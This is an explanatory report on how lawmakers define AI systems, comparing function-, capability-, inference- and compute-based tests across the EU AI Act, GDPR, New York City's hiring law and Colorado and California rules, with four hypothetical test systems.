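# Capability-based and architecture-based definitions of an AI system

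## What a definition of AI must decide

A legal definition of artificial intelligence (AI) determines which software a law covers. Lawmakers need one because the everyday term applies to chess programs, spam filters, chatbots and software that scores loan applications. If a product meets the definition, its maker may have to test it, document it or keep it off the market. None of the law's duties apply to other products, however much harm they do.

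The European Union's AI Act applies its rules for AI systems only to software that meets its definition of an "AI system", according to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025). Even so, the Commission expects that the vast majority of AI systems will face no requirements under the Act, because its duties apply only to prohibited practices, high-risk systems and a few cases where users must know they are dealing with AI. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), a handbook for legislators, describes a similar pattern across the laws it reviews, in which companion terms such as "deployer" and "consequential decision" often determine whom a law binds, and when.

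Legislators are writing many of these definitions. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, count more than 1,200 AI bills in American state legislatures in 2025, of which almost 150 became law. The bills deal with deepfakes, biased decision-making software and rogue AI systems, which have little in common beyond the AI label. In a 2025 comment on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, LawAI argued that a policy against algorithmic discrimination and one against cybersecurity threats concern different systems, and so should use different criteria to decide which systems they cover.

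### Two kinds of definition, four tests

Drafters decide what counts as AI in two main ways. Capability-based definitions classify software by what it does or can do, and architecture-based definitions by how people built it.

The simplest capability-based definition uses a function test, which depends on what the software is for. Such a test covers a program that decides who gets a loan, regardless of how the program is built. A capability test depends instead on what the software can do when measured, for example its score on a set of tasks. A chatbot that can write working computer viruses would meet such a test even if its customers never used it for that.

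Architecture-based definitions can use an inference test or a compute test. The inference test distinguishes systems that use data or encoded knowledge to derive how to produce their outputs from those that only execute rules people wrote. The EU's definition of an AI system is based on this distinction. The compute test counts the arithmetic operations used to build the software. The AI Act, for example, presumes "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations.

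Statutes often mix capability and architecture tests. The US Congress adopted a definition in its 2018 defence authorisation act that Adams and colleagues treat as the origin of many later ones. It has five alternative criteria, including a capability test for systems that perform tasks in unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight, and an architecture test that covers "a set of techniques, including machine learning".

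### Training, models, systems and agents

To train a spam filter, developers collect e-mails that people have labelled "spam" or "not spam". An algorithm then adjusts the numbers in a mathematical formula, called parameters, until the formula's answers largely match the labels. If training goes well, the formula also sorts e-mails that were not in the collection. The European Commission calls this supervised learning. Language models, the technology behind chatbots, begin with self-supervised learning, in which they learn to predict the next fragment of text, so nobody has to label anything. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, and a reward signal marks the ones that worked. All three methods require arithmetic, which engineers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Multiplying two numbers is one FLOP.

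Training produces an AI model. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as the trained parameters plus the architecture, meaning only the structure that puts those parameters to use. It defines an AI system as the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. In early 2023, for example, ChatGPT was a system that ran on the model GPT-3.5. The exact boundary between model and system is disputed, and lawmakers use the terms differently. California's frontier AI statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, defines an "artificial intelligence model" as an "engineered or machine-based system", and the rest of the definition uses nearly the same words as the EU's definition of an AI system.

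Much of a modern AI product lies outside the model. A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. A scaffold is software around the model that gives it prompts, a memory of earlier steps, and tools such as a search engine, and runs it repeatedly. With a scaffold, a model can become an AI agent, which is roughly software that takes in information from its environment and acts on that environment to pursue a goal. Exactly what counts as an agent is also disputed. Many products are also hybrid software, which combines learned components with rules or equations that people wrote.

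### Two meanings of "inference"

Engineers usually use "inference" to mean running a finished model, but in the inference test it means working out how to produce outputs in the first place. A toy example from *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Weitzel, 2025), a survey of legal definitions, shows the difference. A program analyses weather records and finds that the chance of sun is 80 per cent after a sunny day and 40 per cent after a rainy one. Deriving these percentages from the data is inference in the legal sense. When someone later enters that the day is sunny and the program outputs "80 per cent", it is performing inference in the engineer's sense.

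Older, logic-based AI blurs the distinction somewhat. A programmer writes a rule, such as "if A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C, then A is bigger than C", and the program applies it to known facts to reach new ones. The European Commission counts as AI both systems that reason from encoded knowledge and systems that learn from data. It reads the Act's phrase "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" as referring to the stage when developers build the system, and says the phrase covers more than deriving an output from an input.

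Weitzel points out that a sundial turns the angle of the sun into the hour, and a conversion chart turns cups into litres, so both "infer" if the word only means getting a new statement out of an old one. By his count, a quarter of the jurisdictions he surveyed define AI in a way that would include a sundial. His objection is fair against the engineer's sense of "infer" but much weaker against the legal sense, since a sundial does not derive its own method from anything.

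### What researchers and policymakers mean by AI

One way to try to avoid such puzzles is to borrow the definition AI researchers use. In *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, Krafft, Young and colleagues (2019) tried to find out how researchers define AI and whether policymakers share that definition. They sorted definitions with a scheme from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, which separates definitions that compare machines with people ("thinks like a human") from those that set an ideal standard, such as reasoning correctly or achieving a specified goal.

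Krafft and colleagues' first survey drew on 98 AI researchers, of whom 18 wrote a definition, and 72 per cent of those definitions were of the ideal kind. The sample of definitions was tiny, and the two people who classified them initially agreed on only 56 per cent. The second survey, which is more reliable, offered 86 researchers four ready-made definitions, and 65 per cent preferred an ideal one. Krafft and colleagues also examined 40 policy documents by governments, companies and non-profits, and found that 57 per cent of the definitions in them instead stressed a comparison with human thought or behaviour. Fifteen of the documents made recommendations about AI without defining it.

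Krafft and colleagues worried that defining AI by comparison with humans would direct regulators towards hypothetical machines and away from software already in use. Of the researchers they surveyed, 80 per cent agreed that automated licence plate readers are AI, and 74 per cent said the same of software that compares faces with police booking photos. Government employees in an earlier study had not classed either as AI. The concern about overlooking existing software still applies, but the one about hypothetical machines is dated because language models now match or beat people at many tasks that once seemed distinctively human.

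Many policies still define AI by comparing machines with people. Of the 100 policies that Weitzel collected from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies, 32 contain no definition. Of the other 68, 36 describe AI as mimicking some human attribute, and 31 mention inference or reasoning. Weitzel's counts are not strictly comparable with those of Krafft and colleagues, because Weitzel recorded every element of each definition and Krafft and colleagues recorded only the main emphasis.

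As a remedy Krafft and colleagues recommended the 2019 definition of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. It covers machine-based systems that make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for objectives that humans define. Within three years the wording needed repair. As O'Shaughnessy (2022), in *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI*, notes, it arguably left out software that generates images or text, and a draft of the EU's Act had to add the word "content". (O'Shaughnessy calls definitions of this type "capability-based", but he means by it that they list technical competencies instead of comparing machines with people.)

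### What makes a legal definition a good one

A definition is over-inclusive if it covers cases that it should not, given the law's purpose, and under-inclusive if it misses cases that it should cover. O'Shaughnessy gives an example of each problem. In 2017 New York City's council created a task force on the city's use of automated decision systems. A city agency objected that the proposed definition might cover spreadsheet formulas, and by the end of its eighteen months the task force was mostly trying to settle what it was supposed to oversee. A law limited to complex modern systems, on the other hand, would have missed the algorithm that British regulators used to assign school grades in 2020, after the pandemic had stopped exams. The algorithm relied on decades-old statistical methods, yet it raised the same concerns about bias as far more complex software, and high-level civil servants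 resigned over it.

Whether an over-inclusive or an under-inclusive definition is worse depends on what is being regulated. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, calls over-inclusion "a compliance tax", while under-inclusion leaves risky systems unregulated. Weitzel would accept an over-inclusive definition for autonomous weapons, where the main fear is that developers will design systems to avoid the rule, and an under-inclusive one for telemarketing. O'Shaughnessy would start with a broad definition and narrow it only where enforcement requires it or where the harm is unique to complex algorithms. That advice is easier to follow in a law like the AI Act, where a second filter exempts most of the systems that meet the definition.

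Schuett (2019; revised and published in a law journal in 2023) is stricter in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*. He treats both errors as defects and adds four more requirements, drawing on EU and US law and on good legislative practice. A definition must be precise enough to make clear whether a case falls under it. People without expert knowledge should be able to understand it. It should be practicable, so that officials can apply it with little effort and the information they typically have. It should also be flexible enough to remain usable as technology advances.

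Existing definitions of AI do badly on this list. They include game-playing programs that don't need regulation. Some also exclude systems that are dangerous because they fail. If AI means software that achieves its goals, for example, a self-driving car that cannot reliably spot pedestrians is not AI. Many definitions are also vague because they explain "intelligence" with other vague words, such as "goal". Schuett concludes that lawmakers should stop using the term "AI" to set a law's scope. He says they should start from the risk they want to reduce and name its causes, which may be a technique (how the software is made), an application (what it is used for) or a capability (what it can do). His ratings, which he admits are subjective, are as follows.

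| Does the definition meet the requirement? | "AI" | Named techniques | Named applications | Named capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | No | No | Yes | No |
| Not under-inclusive | No | No | No | No |
| Precise | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Understandable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Practicable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flexible | Yes | Unknown | Debatable | Yes |

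Schuett's category of applications corresponds to the function test. His capabilities are mostly yes-or-no powers, such as moving physical objects or making decisions without a human, whereas the capability test described above relies on measurement. Since every column has failures, Schuett advises combining them. His example is a rule for facial recognition systems that are built with supervised learning and used for law enforcement.

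Some lawyers reply that courts routinely handle vague terms and could do the same with "AI". Schuett answers that vagueness comes in degrees, that "AI" is a very vague term, and that leaving the matter to judges only changes who has to solve it. A more serious objection is that definitions based on named techniques go out of date. Weitzel imagines a law on abusive images that defines AI by generative adversarial networks, a common way of making synthetic pictures in 2018. By 2024 most image generators used a different technique, diffusion, so the law would not have covered them. Adams and colleagues similarly warn that tying a definition to current technology "risks freezing a moment in time".

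Schuett partly concedes the point by marking the flexibility of named techniques "unknown", and the objection also applies to his combined rule. Every condition that a drafter adds with an "and" makes the rule less over-inclusive and more under-inclusive. If a police force switched to a face-matching system that learned without labels, the rule would no longer cover it, even if the system misidentified the same people. The objection does little to weaken the other half of his proposal, because "facial recognition for law enforcement" means the same thing whichever technique is used.

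### Four test cases

Four imaginary systems make it possible to compare the tests on equal terms.

The rules engine works out who qualifies for a state benefit and how much each person receives. Programmers wrote all its if-then rules by hand from the legislation.

The scorecard estimates how likely a loan applicant is to default by adding up points for facts such as income and missed payments. Logistic regression, a long-established statistical method, set the points by finding the weights that best fit the records of past borrowers.

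The hiring pipeline passes job applications to a large language model, which ranks the candidates. Fixed, hand-written code then invites the top-ranked candidates to interview and rejects everyone else.

The small-model agent is built around a small language model that its developer trained to imitate a much larger one, a method called distillation. Ordinary code lets the model choose a tool, such as a web browser, then runs the tool and gives the model the result. This loop repeats until the task is done.

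## Definitions by what the software is used to do

A pure function test depends only on what the software is used for, so an official can apply it without examining how the software works. A page of hand-written rules and a neural network both meet the definition if a lender uses them to reject loan applicants.

Drafters must decide whose account of the software's purpose counts, because most software can do several jobs. They must also decide how much of the job the software has to do to meet the definition, because a person often makes the final decision using a score or ranking the software produced.

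### Whose account of the purpose counts

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because they belong to a product, such as a medical device, that already needs an outside safety assessment. Others are high-risk because of their use, and Annex III of the Act lists the uses that count. A system falls under Annex III if a listed use is part of its "intended purpose". That means the use the provider intends, according to its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. (The provider is whoever develops a system and offers it under their own name. Whoever uses the system in their work is the deployer.)

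The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, would make it harder for a provider to avoid the duties by leaving the listed use out of its promotional material. Under the draft, if a provider presents a system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as part of its purpose. Banning them in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or advertising promote them. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

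A customer can also give a system a new purpose. *KI-Agenten und KI-Verordnung*, an article on the German law blog Digitalisierung & Recht, discusses a company that uses a general-purpose AI agent to assess job applications. The company can then become the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties. The article does not treat the agent as high-risk before then. Under the European Commission's stricter draft, an agent advertised for any office task, with no consistent exclusions, could be high-risk from the day it goes on sale.

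### The uses in Annex III

Annex III has eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Within each area, only the uses that the Act names are high-risk, although the Commission can amend the list under certain conditions.

The draft guidelines give many worked examples, several of which classify similar software differently. Software that scores and ranks applicants' answers to decide who gets an interview is high-risk, but software that helps a candidate rewrite a CV for the same vacancy is not, because the candidate controls it. A border gate that compares a traveller's face with the photo in their passport is not on the high-risk list, but it would be if it also searched a criminal database.

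According to the European Commission, software that scores people for a mortgage is high-risk, but software that scores them for a holiday loan is not, because a holiday loan is not an essential service. Software that only sets the price of a loan is not on the high-risk list, but software that assesses the borrower and sets the price in one process is. The list also includes software that assesses risk for health or life insurance, but not for motor insurance.

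Lines like these make the test precise, which is consistent with Schuett's ratings of application-based definitions, but they also leave gaps. The draft covers private health insurance even in countries where the public system treats everyone, but a driver who cannot get to work because an algorithm priced them out of motor insurance has no protection under Annex III.

A provider can claim an exemption for a system with a listed use if the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, detects patterns in past decisions, or does preparatory work for a later assessment. In all four cases, the system is not supposed to materially influence the decision. Software that sorts school applications by the grade applied for can qualify, but software that labels the documents in a visa file "useful" or "less useful" cannot, because the label is already a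 judgement about the case. Software that profiles people, for example by using personal data to predict how well they will work, can never be exempt. Adding a human reviewer is not enough to obtain an exemption.

Providers decide for themselves whether an exemption applies, but they must document their reasons and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

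None of these high-risk duties apply yet. The Act's first bans took effect in February 2025 and its transparency rules in August 2026. Because technical standards were late, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in products with their own safety rules now apply from 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market when the duties start to apply are covered only if their design later changes significantly. Those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

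### How much the software must contribute

Several laws regulate automated decisions directly, and they differ most in how much the software has to contribute to the decision. The table gives the words that set this threshold in six rules, roughly from the narrowest to the broadest. The rules come from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a judgment interpreting it, a New York City law, two sets of Californian regulations and the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026).

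| Rule | Decisions it covers | How much the software must contribute |
|---|---|---|
| California's privacy regulations | Lending, housing, education, jobs, health care | It must replace or "substantially replace" human decision-making |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Any with legal or similarly significant effects | The decision is "based solely on automated processing" |
| The EU court's SCHUFA judgment on Article 22 | The same | The decision-maker "draws strongly" on the software's score |
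| New York City's Local Law 144 | Hiring and promotion | It must "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions |
| Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 | Lending, housing, education, jobs, insurance, health care, public benefits | Its output is a "non-de minimis factor" and affects the outcome |
| California's employment regulations | Jobs | It "makes a decision or facilitates human decision making" |

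Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. The Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that this right can apply even when a bank clerk signs the refusal, although a literal reading would exclude such cases. A lender had refused a loan to someone with a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA replied that it only supplied information and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, there would be a gap in the law, because only the lender would owe the applicant an explanation, while the agency held the information needed to give it.

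California's privacy agency narrowed its regulations before finalising them in September 2025. An earlier draft covered software that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, but the final version covers only software used to "substantially replace" human decision-making. The regulations define this as making a decision without human involvement, although the phrase suggests a matter of degree. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Businesses have until January 2027 to comply.

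California's Civil Rights Council set a much lower threshold in employment regulations that took effect in October 2025. These regulations cover software that ranks job applicants even if a trained recruiter looks at the ranking, reads the applications and makes their own decision, while the state's privacy regulations do not cover the software in that case. The two bodies had different aims. The employment regulations apply existing discrimination law to software, and an employer can discriminate with a tool that only gives advice.

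Colorado has dropped the term "AI". Its 2024 AI Act regulated "high-risk" AI systems, but the state replaced it in May 2026, before its main duties took effect. The new law covers technology that processes personal data and "uses computation" to produce an output that helps someone make a decision about an individual. Its duties apply only if the output is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. Companies must tell people beforehand that they use such technology. After an unfavourable decision, they must explain the software's role within 30 days and offer a human review if that is "commercially reasonable". The duties start on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a lawsuit by x.AI could delay them.

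A definition that begins with "computation" could cover a great deal of software, so the Colorado General Assembly added a list of exclusions, including calculators, databases, spell-checkers and spam filters. Spreadsheets are excluded only if they require human analysis and do not use machine learning. The machine learning condition is a small architecture test in a law that otherwise ignores technique. A similar list of exclusions might have prevented the trouble that New York City's 2017 task force had with spreadsheets.

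### What happened in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-studied of these rules. Since July 2023, it has required employers in the city that use an "automated employment decision tool" to commission an independent audit for race and gender bias every year, publish the results, and tell applicants about the tool. To meet the definition, a tool must derive from machine learning, statistical modelling or similar techniques (the architecture part) and must "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions (the function part).

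The city's consumer and worker protection department interpreted the function part narrowly. A tool meets it only if the employer relies on the tool's score or ranking alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule conclusions from other sources, including people. As *Null Compliance* (2024) points out, two employers can therefore use the same model and have different legal duties, depending on how each describes its internal process. Outsiders cannot easily check these descriptions.

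For that study, 155 student investigators posed as job seekers and looked for audits and notices from 391 employers, about five months after the law took effect. They found 18 published audits and 13 notices, or 5 and 3 per cent of the employers. These counts look very low, since surveys suggest that hiring software is widespread, but they do not show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and others may have decided that their tool did not influence decisions enough for the law to apply. A few may have sent notices by e-mail or published audits where the students did not find them. The study's term for this is "null compliance", meaning that an investigator can count the employers who comply but cannot tell which of the others were required to.

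Employers also have reasons to conclude that the law does not apply to them. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more, and a published audit might provide evidence for one. Nearly all the audits the students found reported a ratio above 0.8, meaning that the tool selected members of the less-favoured group more than four-fifths as often as members of the most-favoured one. American regulators use that figure as a rough threshold for suspecting discrimination. The tools may have been fair, but the study suggests that the pattern could also arise because employers with worse results can choose not to publish them.

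Compliance did not improve much over time. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) searched for every public audit up to November 2024 and found 116, in 44 reports, covering about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that judged New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem, according to a compliance guide, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 problems. The city had received only two complaints in two years, and staff on its complaints line correctly directed only three of the auditors' 12 test calls. The city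 agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

The Comptroller's findings make the low counts harder to interpret, because careless enforcement alone might have persuaded employers that they could ignore the law, even if its definition had been clear. But better-trained inspectors would have solved only part of the problem. According to the Comptroller's newsletter, which the blog 100percentbronx (2025) reposted, the city had particular trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose that they used AI. To establish that an undisclosed tool is covered, an inspector has to find out that it exists and then how much weight the employer gives it.

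That problem comes more from self-assessment that nobody has to report than from function tests themselves. Under the AI Act, providers also judge their own exemptions, but they have to register each one, which gives inspectors a list to start from. Colorado has no comparable register, but its lower threshold gives employers less room to argue that a tool isn't covered. An employer only has to give another criterion equal weight to take a ranking outside the New York law, but in Colorado would have to show that the ranking was trivial or made no difference to the outcome.

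### Companion chatbots

A function test can be based on what a product does for the user emotionally rather than on a decision it makes. California's companion chatbot law, which the governor signed in October 2025, covers AI systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", for example by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. Operators must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human.

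The company's stated purpose matters less here than in the EU. A general chatbot sold as an office assistant could meet the definition if it remembers its users and talks to them like a friend. The word "capable" makes the definition resemble a capability test, but the law includes no way to measure capability, and its main exclusions depend on use. These cover bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance, and video-game characters that can talk only about the game and must not discuss subjects such as self-harm.

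This wording deals well with a risk that developers may not intend. People can become attached to a chatbot that nobody designed as a companion, and a test of intended purpose might miss that risk. The wording is less precise, however. A developer can check whether its software ranks job applicants but would struggle to check whether it meets someone's social needs, and the answer may differ between two users of the same product.

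### Should the law mention the technology at all?

Some critics think even a good definition of AI is a distraction. Paul Waller, a visiting fellow at the University of Bradford, made this case on the public-service website Apolitical while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. He argues that "artificial intelligence" began in 1956 as the name of a field of research, like "physics", and that people later mistook it for the name of a thing. He says they then try to define the thing either with human words such as "learning" and "reasoning" or with a list of mathematical methods, some of them very old. He thinks neither approach gives a law a usable scope.

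Waller starts instead from the purpose of regulation, which he takes to be protecting people from harm that others cause. The methods grouped under AI all produce uncertain outputs, and how much an error matters depends on where someone acts on it. A wrong guess about a tumour can harm someone, unlike a wrong guess about whether a photo shows a dog. He therefore wants regulators to look at each domain, such as medicine, policing or employment, and work out how new methods change the harms there. He welcomed the EU's debate about high-risk applications but thought a technical definition of AI only confused it.

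The argument is persuasive for loans, jobs and benefits, where the harm comes from the decision and a rejected applicant is no better off if the software was simple. Colorado's new law is close to what Waller recommends, and its long list of exclusions shows that the approach still takes some work to draft.

Waller's argument is weakest where he says that laboratory work generally need not concern regulators until it leaves the lab. He compares AI with nuclear physics, saying that lawmakers could ignore E=mc² until people learned to release the energy. But governments restricted who could hold enriched uranium whether or not the holder had chosen a use for it. An AI model that can break into computer networks is also a risk before its developer has decided what to sell it for, because a thief could copy it or a customer could find the ability by accident. A law that lists uses does not cover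 such a model until someone puts it to a listed use.

Waller could reply that selling a dangerous product is also an action that harms people. The European Union took a similar view in July 2026, when it banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. The ban has applied since 2 December. It covers systems intended to make such images, and any system on the market for which they are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and which lacks adequate safeguards. Even this ban applies only once a product is released, so developers may still build the technical capability.

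The reply works for products on sale, but it requires regulators to know which products are dangerous. They can judge a nudification app by the pictures it produces. For a general model with thousands of possible uses, they need a way to assess what it can do, or a rough substitute such as the amount of computation used to train it, and a pure function test provides neither.

### The four test cases

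A pure function test clearly covers the rules engine, since the engine decides who gets a benefit and how much. Article 22 of the GDPR applies if no official takes a real part in the decision, though a law with safeguards may authorise the automation. Colorado's law also lists benefit decisions, but it puts its duties on a "person doing business" in the state, so it is doubtful whether they reach a public agency's own software. Annex III of the AI Act also includes eligibility for benefits, but it applies only to software that meets the Act's definition of an AI system, and hand-written rules may not meet it.

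The scorecard is covered too. Annex III of the AI Act and Colorado's list both include credit scoring, and the SCHUFA judgment brings it under Article 22 of the GDPR if lenders draw strongly on the score. A pure function test applies whatever the statistical technique, but under the AI Act the scorecard must also qualify as an AI system.

The hiring pipeline is the easiest case. Fixed code acts on the model's ranking, so no person makes the decision. The pipeline meets even the narrowest thresholds in the table and almost exactly matches the European Commission's example of a ranking that determines who gets an interview. The Commission would also assess split designs as a whole, so a developer could not avoid this result by dividing the ranking among several AI components that each look harmless.

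These definitions cannot classify the small-model agent until someone decides what to use it for. If an employer uses it to screen applicants, they treat it like the hiring pipeline. If its developer advertises it for every kind of office work, the draft EU guidelines may make it high-risk. But Colorado could exclude it if nobody markets or configures it for consequential decisions and its usage policy forbids them. If a criminal uses it to break into a company's servers, none of the automated-decision laws apply, because no one has made a decision about a loan, a job or a benefit.

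## Definitions by how the software derives its outputs

Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act defines the "AI systems" to which the Act's high-risk duties can apply. Most of the definition fits almost any program, except for the word "infers", on which the inference test depends.

### From a list of techniques to one verb

The OECD's 2019 definition, from which the Act's definition derives, had no inference test. It required only human-defined objectives, outputs such as decisions, and an influence on "real or virtual environments". A payroll program arguably met every condition, because it works out what each employee should receive and then orders the payment.

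In April 2021 the European Commission tried to define AI by listing techniques in an annex to its first draft of the AI Act. The draft covered software that developers had built with any of them. *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), a working paper, reproduces the draft with comments from Hungary, Ireland and France. The annex had three groups of techniques, which were machine learning; logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems; and statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation (a way of updating probabilities as evidence comes in), and search and optimisation methods. The third group included much that most people wouldn't call AI, since polling software uses statistics and a delivery firm's route planner uses optimisation.

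The member states' governments dropped the annex, along with the Commission's power to update it. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), which sets out their version, explains that the definition needed "sufficiently clear criteria for distinguishing AI from more classical software systems". The Council kept only the first two groups and described them in recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law. WSGR Data Advisor's *Council of the EU Proposes Amendments to Draft AI Act* (2022) notes that a system now also had to operate with "elements of autonomy" and infer how to achieve its objectives. A recital added that software using only rules defined by people should not count as AI.

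The list of techniques shrank less than it appears, because the Council of the European Union moved most of the third group into its description of machine learning, where Bayesian estimation, logistic regression and optimisation all reappear as examples. The bigger change was that a program built with a listed technique also had to infer something to count as AI. Under the 2021 draft, it was enough for a program to be built with a statistical method and able to produce a recommendation.

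The OECD revised its own definition in 2023, partly to bring it into line with the laws that the EU and others were preparing. An explanation on the OECD's website gives the reason for each change:

- Objectives no longer have to be "human-defined" and may be "explicit or implicit". Developers never program ChatGPT's objectives directly, because the model acquires them by imitating text and from people's feedback on its answers.
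- "Content" joins the list of outputs, as in the EU's draft, to cover generative AI.
- "Physical" replaces "real", because virtual environments are real too.
- "Adaptiveness after deployment" joins autonomy as a feature that varies between systems. Some speech recognition software, for example, keeps adjusting to its user's voice.
- A system no longer just "makes" predictions. It "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate" them.

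The explanation given for this last change was that an image-recognition network infers how to generate its output when it passes the pixels of a picture through its layers. Engineers use "inference" in this sense, but it does not distinguish AI from other software, because a payroll program also passes its inputs through formulas. The OECD corrected this in a later memorandum. According to the OECD's *What is AI?*, which summarises the memorandum, the phrase also refers to building the system, when a model is derived from inputs or data.

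The AI Act, adopted in 2024, used the OECD's new wording almost unchanged. Recital 12 kept the Council's two groups of techniques and its exclusion of rules "defined solely by natural persons". The main wording that excludes ordinary software is therefore in a recital, which helps courts interpret an EU law but is not itself binding.

### The seven elements of Article 3(1)

The European Commission divides the definition into seven elements. The table applies them to a payroll program that uses only fixed formulas.

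| Element | What it takes to meet it | Does the payroll program meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-based | The system runs on hardware and software of any kind, even a quantum computer | Yes |
| Designed for "varying levels of autonomy" | It generates outputs that no person controls by hand or specifies exactly | Yes |
| "May exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | Nothing, because "may" makes this element optional | Yes |
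| Has "explicit or implicit objectives" | It has a goal, which may be in the code or only apparent from its behaviour | Yes |
| "Infers" how to generate outputs | Its developers used machine learning or a logic- or knowledge-based approach | No |
| Outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | It produces something in these broad categories | Yes |
| Outputs "can influence physical or virtual environments" | It affects objects, data flows or other software | Yes |

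The Commission calls autonomy a necessary condition, but this condition excludes only systems that people operate entirely by hand. Software that calculates a result by itself has some autonomy, even if a clerk types in every figure. The requirement to have objectives is also easy to meet. These objectives are internal to the system, such as answering questions accurately, and differ from the intended purpose that matters for Annex III, such as helping a particular department with its work.

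The type of output doesn't separate AI from other software. The European Commission acknowledges that software has made predictions for decades, and that systems without AI also recommend products. It says AI systems can generally produce "more nuanced outputs", but this is a difference of degree that isn't in Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act.

The remaining criterion is the capacity to infer, which the European Commission describes in one passage as the capacity to generate outputs. That description would include the payroll program, so the Commission has to rely on the two groups of techniques in recital 12 to exclude it. In practice, the inference test therefore still depends on a list of techniques, though a shorter and vaguer one than the list in the 2021 annex.

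### Machine learning and encoded knowledge

Besides machine learning, recital 12 of the EU's 2024 AI Act covers systems that infer from "encoded knowledge or symbolic representation of the task to be solved", so a program from the 1970s can qualify as an AI system.

The Council of the European Union described such systems as usually having two parts. Human experts write a knowledge base of facts and rules. A separate program, the inference engine, searches the knowledge base for rules that match the case and chains them together. In a simplified medical example, one rule might say that a fever with a stiff neck suggests meningitis, and another that suspected meningitis calls for a spinal fluid test. When a doctor enters the two symptoms, the engine recommends the test, although nobody wrote a rule directly linking those symptoms to it.

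The European Commission names early expert systems for medical diagnosis as a prominent example of AI built this way. These systems learn nothing from data, and people supply all their rules. They differ from ordinary programs in that their programmers did not decide in advance which rules to combine, or in what order.

This difference in design need not affect patients. If the knowledge base is small, a programmer can work through all the combinations of symptoms and write an if-then rule for each. The new program would give every patient the same advice as the old one, but recital 12 would exclude it because it would consist only of rules that people defined for automatic execution. The Commission seems unsure which expert systems count as AI. Later in the same guidelines, it refers to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" that cannot cope with complex situations, without saying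 how they differ from the expert systems it counts as AI.

The OECD gives a better reason for including systems of this type. It says that the people who encode the knowledge supply part of the intelligence, but that the system can add to it through complex reasoning. The OECD's example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Engineers gave Deep Blue the rules of chess, which were enough for it to play legal moves but not good ones. Its good moves came largely from reasoning about how the game might continue.

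### What the Commission excludes

The European Commission also describes systems that it considers outside the definition. It concedes that some of them can infer "in a narrow manner", but says they have only a "limited capacity to analyse patterns and adjust autonomously their output". The excluded systems are used for mathematical optimisation, basic data processing, classical heuristics and simple prediction. The Commission mentions logistic regression under mathematical optimisation.

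Basic data processing falls outside the definition of an AI system because it follows fixed instructions, with no learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage. The Commission's examples include a database that finds every customer who bought a product last month, a spreadsheet without AI features, and software that tests whether a survey result is statistically significant. A sales dashboard also falls outside the definition because it displays averages and trends without recommending what to sell.

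Classical heuristics are rules of thumb for finding a good answer when an exact one would take too long. The Commission's example is a chess program that uses the minimax algorithm. It looks several moves ahead, assumes that the opponent will always choose the strongest reply, and scores the resulting positions with a formula. Deep Blue also combined a search through future moves with a scoring formula. The Commission therefore excludes a kind of program that the OECD treats as AI, although their definitions use nearly the same words. The guidelines also seem inconsistent on this point, since the Commission lists "search and optimisation methods" among the logic- and knowledge-based approaches that make a system AI.

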